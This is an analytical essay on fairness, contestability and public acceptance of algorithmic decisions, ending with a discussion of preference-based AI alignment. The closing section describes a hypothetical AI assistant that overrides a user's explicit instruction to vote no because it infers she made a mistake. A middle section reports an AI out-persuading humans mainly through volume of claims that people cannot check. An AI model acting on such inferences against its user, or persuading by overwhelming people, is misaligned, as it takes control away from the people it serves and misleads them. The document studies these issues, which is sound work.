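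Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested two kinds of explanation on groups that used an algorithm to divide goods. Describing the algorithm's standards of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing people how everyone's inputs had led to the result raised some fairness ratings and lowered others. An explanation that lowers ratings may still have succeeded, because it can show people that others got more of what they asked for, which may be a good reason to object.

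People who want to challenge a decision often object to the rule behind it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI. A counterfactual explanation takes the factors and weights as given, so it would not have addressed either complaint. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) therefore argues that organisations should also explain why they built and deployed the system.

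### Staff who overruled the algorithm they understood

Being able to see how an algorithm works can make people less willing to follow it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were employees who used the algorithms as tools, so the results apply only by analogy to people affected by algorithmic recommendations.

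The employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. For half of their decisions, the recommendation was based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was too complex to follow. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted the complex model's recommendations more often and performed better with it.

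Employees can easily second-guess the simple formula. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 20 bags in the last three weeks, and the formula weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6, or about 16 bags. An employee can decide that last week's 20 was a fluke and send 12. In interviews with 14 people at the company, DeStefano and colleagues found a pattern they call *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which employees rejected recommendations because they thought they understood the situation better than they did. According to Brown, overruling the simple formula led to emptier shelves and lower sales.

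Employees in the experiment knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model, and the researchers think this was part of why they accepted it. An equally opaque model without that backing might have done worse than the formula, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding an algorithm's workings is enough to make people follow it.

Planners still have reason to show families the assumptions behind a timetable, because families can only correct the assumptions they can see. Tapestry could use its sales figures to check whether an employee had been right to overrule the formula. But a mother who objects that the timetable assumes she can leave for work at nine is describing her own life and is probably right.

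### Rationales that persuade without informing

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such justifications improve decisions. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. Evaluators either worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, or saw the recommendation with written reasons.

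Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help did better than those without it. The AI's written reasons made them more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions further. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), shows that on objective criteria, evaluators followed the AI about as often with reasons as without. On subjective criteria, where they had fewer facts to check the reasons against, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

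Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the research in which only recommendations given without written reasons improved decisions. The reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. The two versions differ on whether evaluators who saw the reasons did better than those working alone, but adding reasons did not help in either version.

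This is probably because the model generates the rationale as plausible text, just as it generates the recommendation, rather than recording how it reached that recommendation. A wrong recommendation can therefore come with reasons as convincing as those for a right one.

Other experiments on users had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the explanations were. In an experiment reported in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

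MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* says that the organisation explored using AI-written reasons in its feedback to competition applicants but isn't ready to do so. Its caution seems wise, because such feedback might lead a rejected applicant to spend a year fixing a weakness that had nothing to do with the rejection.

People seem to want reasons that are both true and easy to follow. In Keswani and colleagues' survey on human-like reasoning, which included questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than half the participants rated truthful explanations of the AI's process as essential or very desirable, and more than half said the same of explanations that are easy to understand. Developers may have to choose between the two, since the easiest explanation to follow may be false. The survey compared only equally accurate AIs, so it can't show how many correct decisions people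 would give up for reasoning they recognise.

The benefits office could test its letters by checking who appeals after reading them. Suppose it refuses 100 families, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 percent of both groups appeal when they get no explanation. That makes 20 appeals, 2 of them justified. A persuasive letter might halve both rates, leaving 10 appeals, 1 of them justified. An informative letter might lower the rate to 10 percent among the 90 families rightly refused and raise it to 60 percent among the 10 wrongly refused, which makes 15 appeals, 6 of them justified. An office that only wanted fewer appeals would choose the persuasive letter, although the informative one would reveal five more mistakes.

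### What a little control buys

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for ways to make people more willing to use algorithms they know to be imperfect. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for better predictions. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the people who couldn't change the model's predictions, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20.

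In a second experiment with 816 people, the amount of control hardly mattered:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who chose the model and could adjust its predictions by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average, which is tiny compared with the model's typical error. People who could make adjustments also earned more, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

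These participants were forecasters choosing a tool, and each person's adjustments affected only their own bonus. The finding is useful to a planner, but also worrying. A district might win over many families by letting each school move its opening time by five minutes, but this would do almost nothing for a six-year-old who has to catch a bus in the dark.

The groups that Lee and colleagues studied were in a position closer to the families', because they had to live with the division. Members could rearrange the algorithm's result together after seeing it, which the researchers call *outcome control*. This consistently improved perceived fairness. People could fit the division to circumstances the algorithm didn't know about, and some came to see that no division would give everyone what they wanted. That realization may matter even when a group changes little.

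### Putting a price on exceptions

Thousands of families can't rearrange a timetable together, but a district can show them what each change would cost. Suppose a new timetable would save $15 million a year, and letting a school keep its old hours costs $0.3 million of that:

| Schools that keep their old hours | Cost of the exceptions | Savings left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $15 million |
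| 10 | $3 million | $12 million |
| 25 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 50 | $15 million | $0 |

If a teacher costs $100,000 a year, exempting ten schools means giving up 30 teachers. Residents will still disagree about whether avoiding the worst disruptions is worth losing those teachers, but they will now be arguing about the same specific choice.

Treating the price of an exception as constant is a simplification, because the price depends on which other exceptions the district grants. Suppose two schools would share buses under the new timetable, with the first opening at 7:30 and the second at 8:30. If only the first returns to its old time of 8:30, both need their buses at once and the district has to pay for more. If the second also returns to its old time of 9:30, they can share again, and the two exceptions together cost nothing extra. The district therefore has to recalculate the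 price for every combination, which a fast tool like San Francisco's spreadsheet makes practical.

The district also has to choose which ten schools to exempt. If it exempts the first ten to ask, it will probably favour schools whose parents have free evenings and know how to write to a superintendent. The evidence for this is indirect. At Tapestry, the employees who overruled the formula were those who felt sure they understood it, and in Boston, schools with more disadvantaged students answered the district's survey less often. The district could instead rank schools by the share of parents who work fixed shifts, and publish the ranking before it grants any exemptions. Some schools would still miss out under that rule, but not because they hadn't asked.

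### What people make of a right to appeal

In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a story in which a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to someone called Kim. The story varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the decision. The loan was for a house in some versions and a holiday in others, which made no clear difference to the effects of the other three factors.

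Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. Waldman and Martin, however, found that putting a human in charge makes public decisions seem more legitimate. The findings may differ because the bank employee saw only some of the cases. People's view of the procedure predicted their overall fairness rating much better than their view of the information did.

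Participants rated, from −3 to 3, whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence over the result:

| Kim's options after the refusal | Voice | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information, and the same system decides again | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Have a different person make a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal helped, but every average rating stayed below zero. Participants apparently didn't count a chance to object after the decision as having a say in it. Part of the improvement in the procedure's rating is almost automatic, because one of its seven questions asked whether a decision could be corrected, and answers to that question improved the most. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier study by Vaccaro and others in which no form of appeal improved perceived fairness.

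Everyone in the experiment was judging a stranger's loan, and nobody learned how an appeal turned out. A real applicant who spends three weeks on an appeal and is refused again may think worse of the bank than one who could not appeal.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

People need an argument to appeal a decision, but the explanations that organisations usually give were often not designed to provide one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes *recourse*, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which gives them grounds to demand that a past decision be revoked. If the office tells Rosa that it would have paid her if her rent had been €50 higher, she knows what would have changed the result, but not whether the refusal was wrong.

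*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for a challenge. The strongest is that the decision was wrong about the person, and the next is that the information in the file didn't justify it. The two weakest concern only errors in how the algorithm treats similar cases. The paper argues that explanations of the algorithm, even combined with common sense, can establish only the two weakest. For example, an explanation might reveal that the algorithm pays a family just like Rosa's but with one fewer child. That looks absurd, but the mistake may be paying the smaller family.

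Better evidence may come from outside the explanation. Suppose the office could have bought any of five algorithms, all equally accurate overall, and four of them would have paid Rosa. Her refusal depended on which one the office happened to buy. Computer scientists call this *predictive multiplicity*, and it gives her a stronger argument than the comparison with the other family. It would also help her to know that the algorithm's confidence score for refusing her was barely higher than its score for paying her. She cannot find out either fact unless the office has to disclose it.

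Rosa may also need help from another person. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people facing such decisions wanted to make sense of them with someone, get support in contesting them, and see the right people held responsible. For Rosa, that could mean a caseworker who goes through the file with her, an adviser who helps write the appeal, and the name of the official responsible for the result.

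### Rights to explanation and review in Europe

If Rosa lived in the European Union, she would have some of these protections by law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express their view, and to contest the decision. A benefits office would more likely rely on a law authorising the decision, and that law would then determine Rosa's safeguards.

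Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a caseworker really makes the decision. However, in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a caseworker signs whatever the algorithm recommends.

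The GDPR doesn't explicitly guarantee an explanation of an individual decision, as Yurrita and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2025, in a case about a woman refused a mobile-phone contract. It ruled that people have a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

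Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a human made them with the help of AI. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

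The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is debatable whether the right already applies. Until December 2027, Rosa would have a stronger case under the GDPR.

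Neither article would help parents with a school timetable. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals that use their personal data, and school opening times are not on the AI Act's list.

### Appeals that leave the rule in place

Appeals can also work as intended and still leave most of the harm uncorrected. If a third of the 30 eligible families that the strict setting refuses each year appeal, and the reviewer corrects 8 of those 10 cases, 22 families still go without money they were entitled to. The generous setting would leave only 10 such families even if nobody appealed, though the office would pay 40 more families that don't qualify. Only the council can make that trade, because a reviewer decides one file at a time.

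The reviewer could at least record why each refusal was overturned and send the council the totals. But successful appeals reveal only cases in which the office broke the council's rule. If the rule excludes everyone who has lived in the city for less than a year, a newcomer about to lose her home will lose her appeal because the office followed the rule, and her case will not appear in the totals.

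## Judging whether acceptance was earned and whether a refusal may be overridden

An institution could be wrong to treat acceptance as proof that a decision is acceptable, or refusal as proof that it isn't. Newcomers who lose their appeals against the one-year rule will probably tell other newcomers not to bother appealing. The benefits office then receives fewer appeals every year and may report that people have come to accept the rule. A school district, on the other hand, may drop a good timetable because 120 angry parents filled in a form.

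### Wanting only what seems possible

A newcomer who doesn't appeal may be resigned, meaning she still wants the money but thinks an appeal is hopeless. An interviewer can detect resignation by asking whether she would apply if the rule changed. The problem is harder to detect if she no longer wants help. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a desire that has shrunk to fit what a person can get.

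Elster's *Sour Grapes* uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire changes without his noticing, whereas a Buddhist might choose to give it up. Elster argues that if people's desires could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help a government choose between policies.

Amartya Sen objected to measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires for a similar reason. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that a hungry, homeless person may have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) discusses his view that disadvantaged people tend not to notice their own illnesses. In Indian surveys, people in Bihar report far fewer ailments than people in Kerala, although people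 in Kerala live longer. But Kerala has more old people and better access to doctors, so the difference doesn't prove that people in Bihar have learned to overlook illness.

Suppose a newcomer tells the office that her family is fine sleeping in her cousin's damp garage. The philosopher Serene Khader would call this an adaptive preference if it is inconsistent with the woman's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she probably wouldn't have formed it in better ones. Khader also warns against mistaking other preferences for adaptive ones. The woman may have chosen the garage to keep her children at their school, in which case she has made a painful trade-off and knows what she is missing.

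The evidence that adaptation is common is mixed. Robeyns cites a study of Britons born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds chose to stay in full-time education when they could. She also cites a development scholar who found only limited support for the adaptation argument. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them distinguishes the good ones. A father who couldn't get a later school start may come to enjoy the early mornings, think it over, and be glad that he changed.

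That standard works well for the father but less well for the woman in the garage, because her appraisal may have adapted too. The office has no right to tell her she is unhappy, but it also can't use her contentment to defend the one-year rule if the rule led her to expect nothing.

### Having a say that changes nothing

A consultation is token if the decision-maker would choose the same plan whatever people said. The council could hold six hearings on the one-year rule after passing a budget that depends on keeping it. Residents might still leave the hearings more satisfied, as the display in the experiment on lost votes raised trust in results that the researchers had fixed.

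A plan can stay the same after a genuine consultation, either because residents agreed with it or because the council considered their objections and found them weak. What the council wrote down before the hearings is more informative. If it listed the parts it was willing to change and the kind of evidence that would persuade it, residents can check whether it did what it said it would.

Opponents of a plan can also organise votes that have no legal force. In September 2006, Stockholm voted on whether to keep a charge for driving into the city centre, and some surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding votes. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, notes that these were all municipalities with liberal or conservative majorities where polls showed that most residents opposed the charge. The combined votes gave a majority against it, but this total is a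 poor measure of opinion across the region because the surrounding municipalities likely to vote yes hadn't held votes.

People can also have influence over one question and none over a more important one. San Francisco families ranked schools, and their rankings affected which child went where but not how good each school was. *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a 2026 sociology paper based on surveys and interviews with parents in the district, argues that ranking schools helps make the assignments seem legitimate by drawing attention to the process and the family's part in it. Handing the decision to an algorithm also makes it harder to see that the schools have unequal resources and that this inequality follows residential segregation.

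Suppose 100 families rank a school with a science laboratory first and a school without one second, and each school has 50 seats. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, every child has the same chance of getting into the first school. Parents whose children miss out may blame bad luck, and could reasonably call the draw fair. But 50 children still have no laboratory, and nobody has asked the parents whether the district should build a second one.

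The paper also reports that families see these school assignment systems as opaque, unpredictable and unfair, so it doesn't show that ranking keeps parents happy. Parents also mean different things by fairness, depending partly on race, class and where they live. Interviews in a district where everyone ranks schools can't establish how parents would have judged the same assignments without ranking. That would require a comparison with families whose district assigned them a school without asking them to rank any.

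### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive machine

A district could also win acceptance by persuading people, which is legitimate if it gives them good reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

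The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
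| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that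 partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI therefore changed what people did as well as what they said, though only £1 was at stake.

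Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

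A district that gave every parent such a conversation just before a survey could report a large rise in support. Most of that support would be gone by the following year, when the children would still be getting up at the new time. The participants were paid volunteers discussing national policy, and parents may be harder to persuade about their own child's morning. Fading support wouldn't prove that the district had misled anyone, because people forget good arguments too. But the district can't use a survey taken straight after the conversation to tell parents who have understood the plan from parents who have just read 37 claims in its favour.

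### When a fifth of the people send most of the objections

Suppose a new timetable affects 1,000 people. It costs 200 of them an hour of free time a day and gives the other 800 an extra 20 minutes each. The district asks everyone for comments. Of the people who lose, 60 percent respond, all against the plan. Of the people who gain, 10 percent respond, all in favour. The share of responses against the plan is

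$$\frac{200 \times 0.60}{200 \times 0.60 + 800 \times 0.10} = \frac{120}{120 + 80} = 60\%$$

The losers are only 20 percent of the people affected. A newspaper could accurately report that most responses opposed the plan, and readers would wrongly conclude that most people did.

The district can correct for this because it can tell from the timetable who loses. It divides each group's responses by that group's response rate, which gives 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 against and 80 ÷ 0.1 = 800 in favour. As with San Francisco's survey, this can't correct for differences within a group. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few answers from the winners, each of which now stands for ten people. If five of the 80 winners who responded had voted against their own gain, like the mother in household A, the estimated opposition would rise by 50 people.

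The correction disproves the claim that most people object, but it doesn't address the objection itself. The difference in response rates is also informative, since people are more likely to fill in a form when they have a lot to lose. But it is an imperfect guide, because people who work two jobs may have the most to lose and no time to respond. Attendance at a meeting, like the one in Boston, is an imperfect guide for the same reason.

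### Stockholm tries a charge before voting on it

A refusal may also fade once people have lived with the change. Stockholm's politicians introduced their road charge against public opinion. The city's mayor had promised before the election that there would be no charge, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. From January to July 2006, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Traffic into and out of the area fell by about 22 percent, and congestion by 30 to 50 percent. In September, 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007.

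Eliasson compares six surveys that asked residents how they would vote. The figures leave out people who didn't know:

| Year | Stage | Would vote for the charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

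The rise in support does not seem to be fully explained by people seeing the traffic clear and learning that the charge worked. Belief in its benefits rose somewhat in 2006, but by 2010 and 2011 it had dropped back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15 to 53 percent.

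Another possibility is that people learned the charge did less harm than they had feared. Eliasson finds some evidence for this in interviews, but doubts it can explain a rise of similar size among people who didn't own a car. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed Gothenburg residents twice about that city's charge (*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, 2014). They concluded that status quo bias was the main reason attitudes changed, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

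Asking people why they changed their minds wouldn't have helped much, because many didn't remember doing so. In 2006, 29 percent said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When a 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13 percent said so.

Eliasson favours the explanation that few people had a settled opinion about road pricing, so they judged it by association with something more familiar, such as taxes or the environment. The campaign before the trial turned it into a moral fight about cars and a broken promise. The referendum then gave the charge democratic backing, and a deal between the regional and national governments put the money towards a new motorway, which reassured drivers that nobody was trying to get rid of them. The argument became less heated, and people began to treat the charge like any other traffic rule.

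On this evidence, people in Stockholm came to accept the congestion charge mainly because they got used to it and the debate calmed down, and partly through learning. If people favour whatever is in place, the same bias probably inflated both the opposition in 2005 and the support in 2011, so neither figure is much use for judging whether the charge deserved acceptance. The measured fall in congestion and who pays the charge are better evidence.

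The vote is more informative than the later polls because the city had switched off the charge at the end of July, so by September residents had recently driven both with and without it. The campaign group T&E points out in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that Edinburgh held its vote before its charge took effect, and a clear majority rejected the charge. Edinburgh's voters might also have changed their minds after a trial, but a comparison of two cities can't establish that.

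Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce an unpopular policy because voters will like it later. As a general rule, this would justify too much, since people also get used to things that are bad for them. A better defence of Stockholm's congestion charge trial than its later popularity is that it had an end date and the people who paid most of the charge could vote to stop it.

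### Comparing complaints one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to judge a refusal without counting supporters, now or later. On his view, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, and that many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one large one. I can't reasonably reject a plan that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more.

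In the case of the 1,000 people, suppose the district could also adopt a milder timetable that costs the 200 people only 15 minutes each and gives the 800 people 8 minutes each. A person's complaint against a plan is how much worse off they are under it than under the plan that would suit them best:

| Timetable | Each of the 200 | Each of the 800 | Total | Largest single complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
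| Current | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| New | −60 | +20 | +4,000 | 60 minutes |
| Milder | −15 | +8 | +3,400 | 15 minutes |

The new timetable has the highest total, so it is the technically sound recommendation. But each of the 200 people has a 60-minute complaint against it, and nobody has a complaint that large against either alternative, so they can reasonably reject it. The milder timetable is different because each of them would lose 15 minutes under it, whereas keeping the current one would deny each of the 800 people a gain of 20, so they can't reasonably reject it. If 120 of the 200 people filled in the form against the milder timetable too, the district could overrule them, provided it had the right to decide.

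The number of forms doesn't affect this result, because the test is what people *could* reasonably reject, whether or not they do. The newcomer who never complained may have strong grounds for rejecting the one-year rule, even though a parent who shouts at every meeting may have none. Comments are still useful, because they are how the district learns that someone would lose their job over an hour's loss, a much heavier burden than 60 minutes suggests.

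Minutes are only a stand-in for the reasons Scanlon has in mind, which needn't concern welfare. People could reject a principle that hands out burdens by race even if a lottery would have given them the same burden. Similarly, if the district had placed the losses on one neighbourhood because its residents rarely complain, they could object to that as well as to the lost time. Scanlon's test also applies to general principles more than to single decisions, so a fuller analysis would consider whether the same people lose every time the district changes its hours. (The next section covers contractualist proposals for AI.)

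### Why totals still matter

A utilitarian would reply that the test ignores how many people benefit. If the new timetable saved 20 minutes a day for 80,000 people instead of 800, the largest complaint would still be 60 minutes, so the 200 people could still reject it. The 80,000 would then forgo a total of 1.6 million minutes a day.

The philosopher Derek Parfit makes the point with higher stakes. Suppose Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we intervene. We can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue's claim to 40 extra years is stronger than anyone else's claim to five, so comparing claims one at a time favours Blue. Parfit thinks this answer is clearly wrong, and that seems right.

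However, adding everything up also has unwelcome results. In another of Parfit's cases, Blue faces 100 days of pain and some other people face 10 days each, and we can help either Blue or the others. Judged by total pain, we should help the others once there are eleven of them, but Parfit expects most people to say we should help Blue. Oregon's commissioners reacted similarly when their formula ranked tooth caps next to appendectomies.

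Some philosophers take a middle position, the *Relevance View*, on which smaller claims can be added together only if each is serious enough compared with the largest claim. In the timetable case, the answer would then depend on whether gaining 20 minutes is serious enough compared with losing 60. If it is, the 800 people's total gain of 16,000 minutes outweighs the total loss of 12,000. If it isn't, their gains don't count against the losses. A real timetable has dozens of groups with competing claims, and van Gils (2019) argues in a philosophy thesis that the view works only when there are at most two.

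The theories disagree more about Blue than about the 1,000 people. The new timetable has the highest total only if a lost minute matters less than about 1.07 times as much as a gained one (9,600 ÷ 9,000). Between that ratio and about 2.13 (6,400 ÷ 3,000), the milder timetable has a higher total than both the new and current ones. Each minute of an hour taken from a parent on fixed shifts surely matters more than each of 20 minutes added to someone else's evening. A utilitarian who accepts this has reason to side with the 200 people against the new timetable, and the district should focus on finding milder plans.

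### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who has to judge a claim that people accept a plan, or a demand to drop it, can start with these questions:

| Question | What the reviewer does | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom did the district ask? | Compares the responses with the number of people in each affected group | The people who lose most are missing, or they make up most of the responses |
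| What did people understand? | Asks them to describe what the plan does to their own household and to the worst-affected one | They support the goals but don't know their child's new hours |
| Could people refuse? | Finds out what a refusal would have changed, and what it would have cost them | The district had already signed the contract, or people needed the money |
| Does acceptance survive counter-arguments? | Shows a random half of the respondents the best case against the plan | Support is much lower in that half |
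| Does it survive time? | Asks the same people again months later | Support has faded, or people have stopped expecting anything better |
| Can the district reverse the decision? | Finds out who can end the plan, by when and at what cost | Some of the losses are permanent |

Support for a timetable might be 70 percent among parents who have read the district's leaflet, but only 45 percent among those who have also read the case against the timetable. The opponents may have supplied a missing fact, or they may just write well. The reviewer can check both texts for errors. They can also have the same AI argue for the timetable with one group of parents and against it with another. If support rises by 13 points in the first group and falls by 13 in the second, the survey result mostly depends on which side parents heard last.

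Support that comes from persuasion tends to fade, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, while support that comes from habit tends to grow, as it did in Stockholm. A poll taken a year later is therefore distorted much less by persuasion but more by habit. The district needs to measure some effects directly, such as how much children sleep and how many parents had to change jobs.

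Whether the district can reverse a decision matters most when it plans to overrule people. It may have misjudged how much the 200 people would lose, and a one-year trial limits the harm from that mistake. For the trial to be a real test, the district should decide beforehand what to measure, and the old timetable should return automatically unless the board votes to keep the new one. Even then, ending the plan may not undo its effects on people. A mother who loses her job in October because of the new hours won't get it back when the trial ends in June, so the district should make an exception for her before the trial begins.

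## Whether AI should be aligned with preferences, values or fair procedure

If a school timetable would make a mother lose her job, a district employee who hears about her and has the authority to help can make an exception. If the district hands the timetable to an AI system, the system's developers must decide in advance what it will do when people refuse the plan it ranks highest. They could design it to satisfy people's preferences, to act on the values behind those preferences, or to follow a procedure that people have reason to accept.

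Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, the mother in household A has a personal AI assistant that answers her letters. It calculates that the new timetable would give her an extra hour a day and drafts a yes vote, but she tells it to vote no. In the second, the district's AI system picks the timetable that takes an hour a day from each of 200 people and gives 800 others 20 minutes each, and the 200 refuse it.

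### A refusal as evidence of what someone wants

Much alignment research would treat both refusals as information about preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample is skewed toward papers that do this, because they collected papers that cite four well-known ones, at least three of which are about training AI on human feedback.

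Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preferentist and break it into four theses. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility, the average satisfaction over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The third is that an AI system is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The fourth is that it is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences. Few researchers defend all four, but most methods assume at least two.

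A system that learns from choices needs a model of how wants lead to choices. Developers often assume *Boltzmann rationality*:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

Here *P(c)* is the probability that a person chooses option *c*, and 𝔼[*U(c)*] is its expected utility to them. The number *β* measures how reliably they choose what they want. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they almost always take the best option. (With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.)

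Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that the mother cares only about her own time, which would make the new timetable worth +3 to her. It sees a 10 percent chance that she cares so much about her neighbours that the timetable is worth −3. The current timetable is worth 0 either way. Her "no" is *e*<sup>3*β*</sup> times as likely if she cares about her neighbours as if she cares only about her time. If *β* is 1, that is about 20 times, so the assistant becomes only 31 percent sure that she cares only about her time, and it votes no. If *β* is 0.1, her "no" is only 1.35 times as likely. The assistant remains 87 percent sure that she cares only about her time and has made a mistake, so it votes yes to maximise her expected satisfaction.

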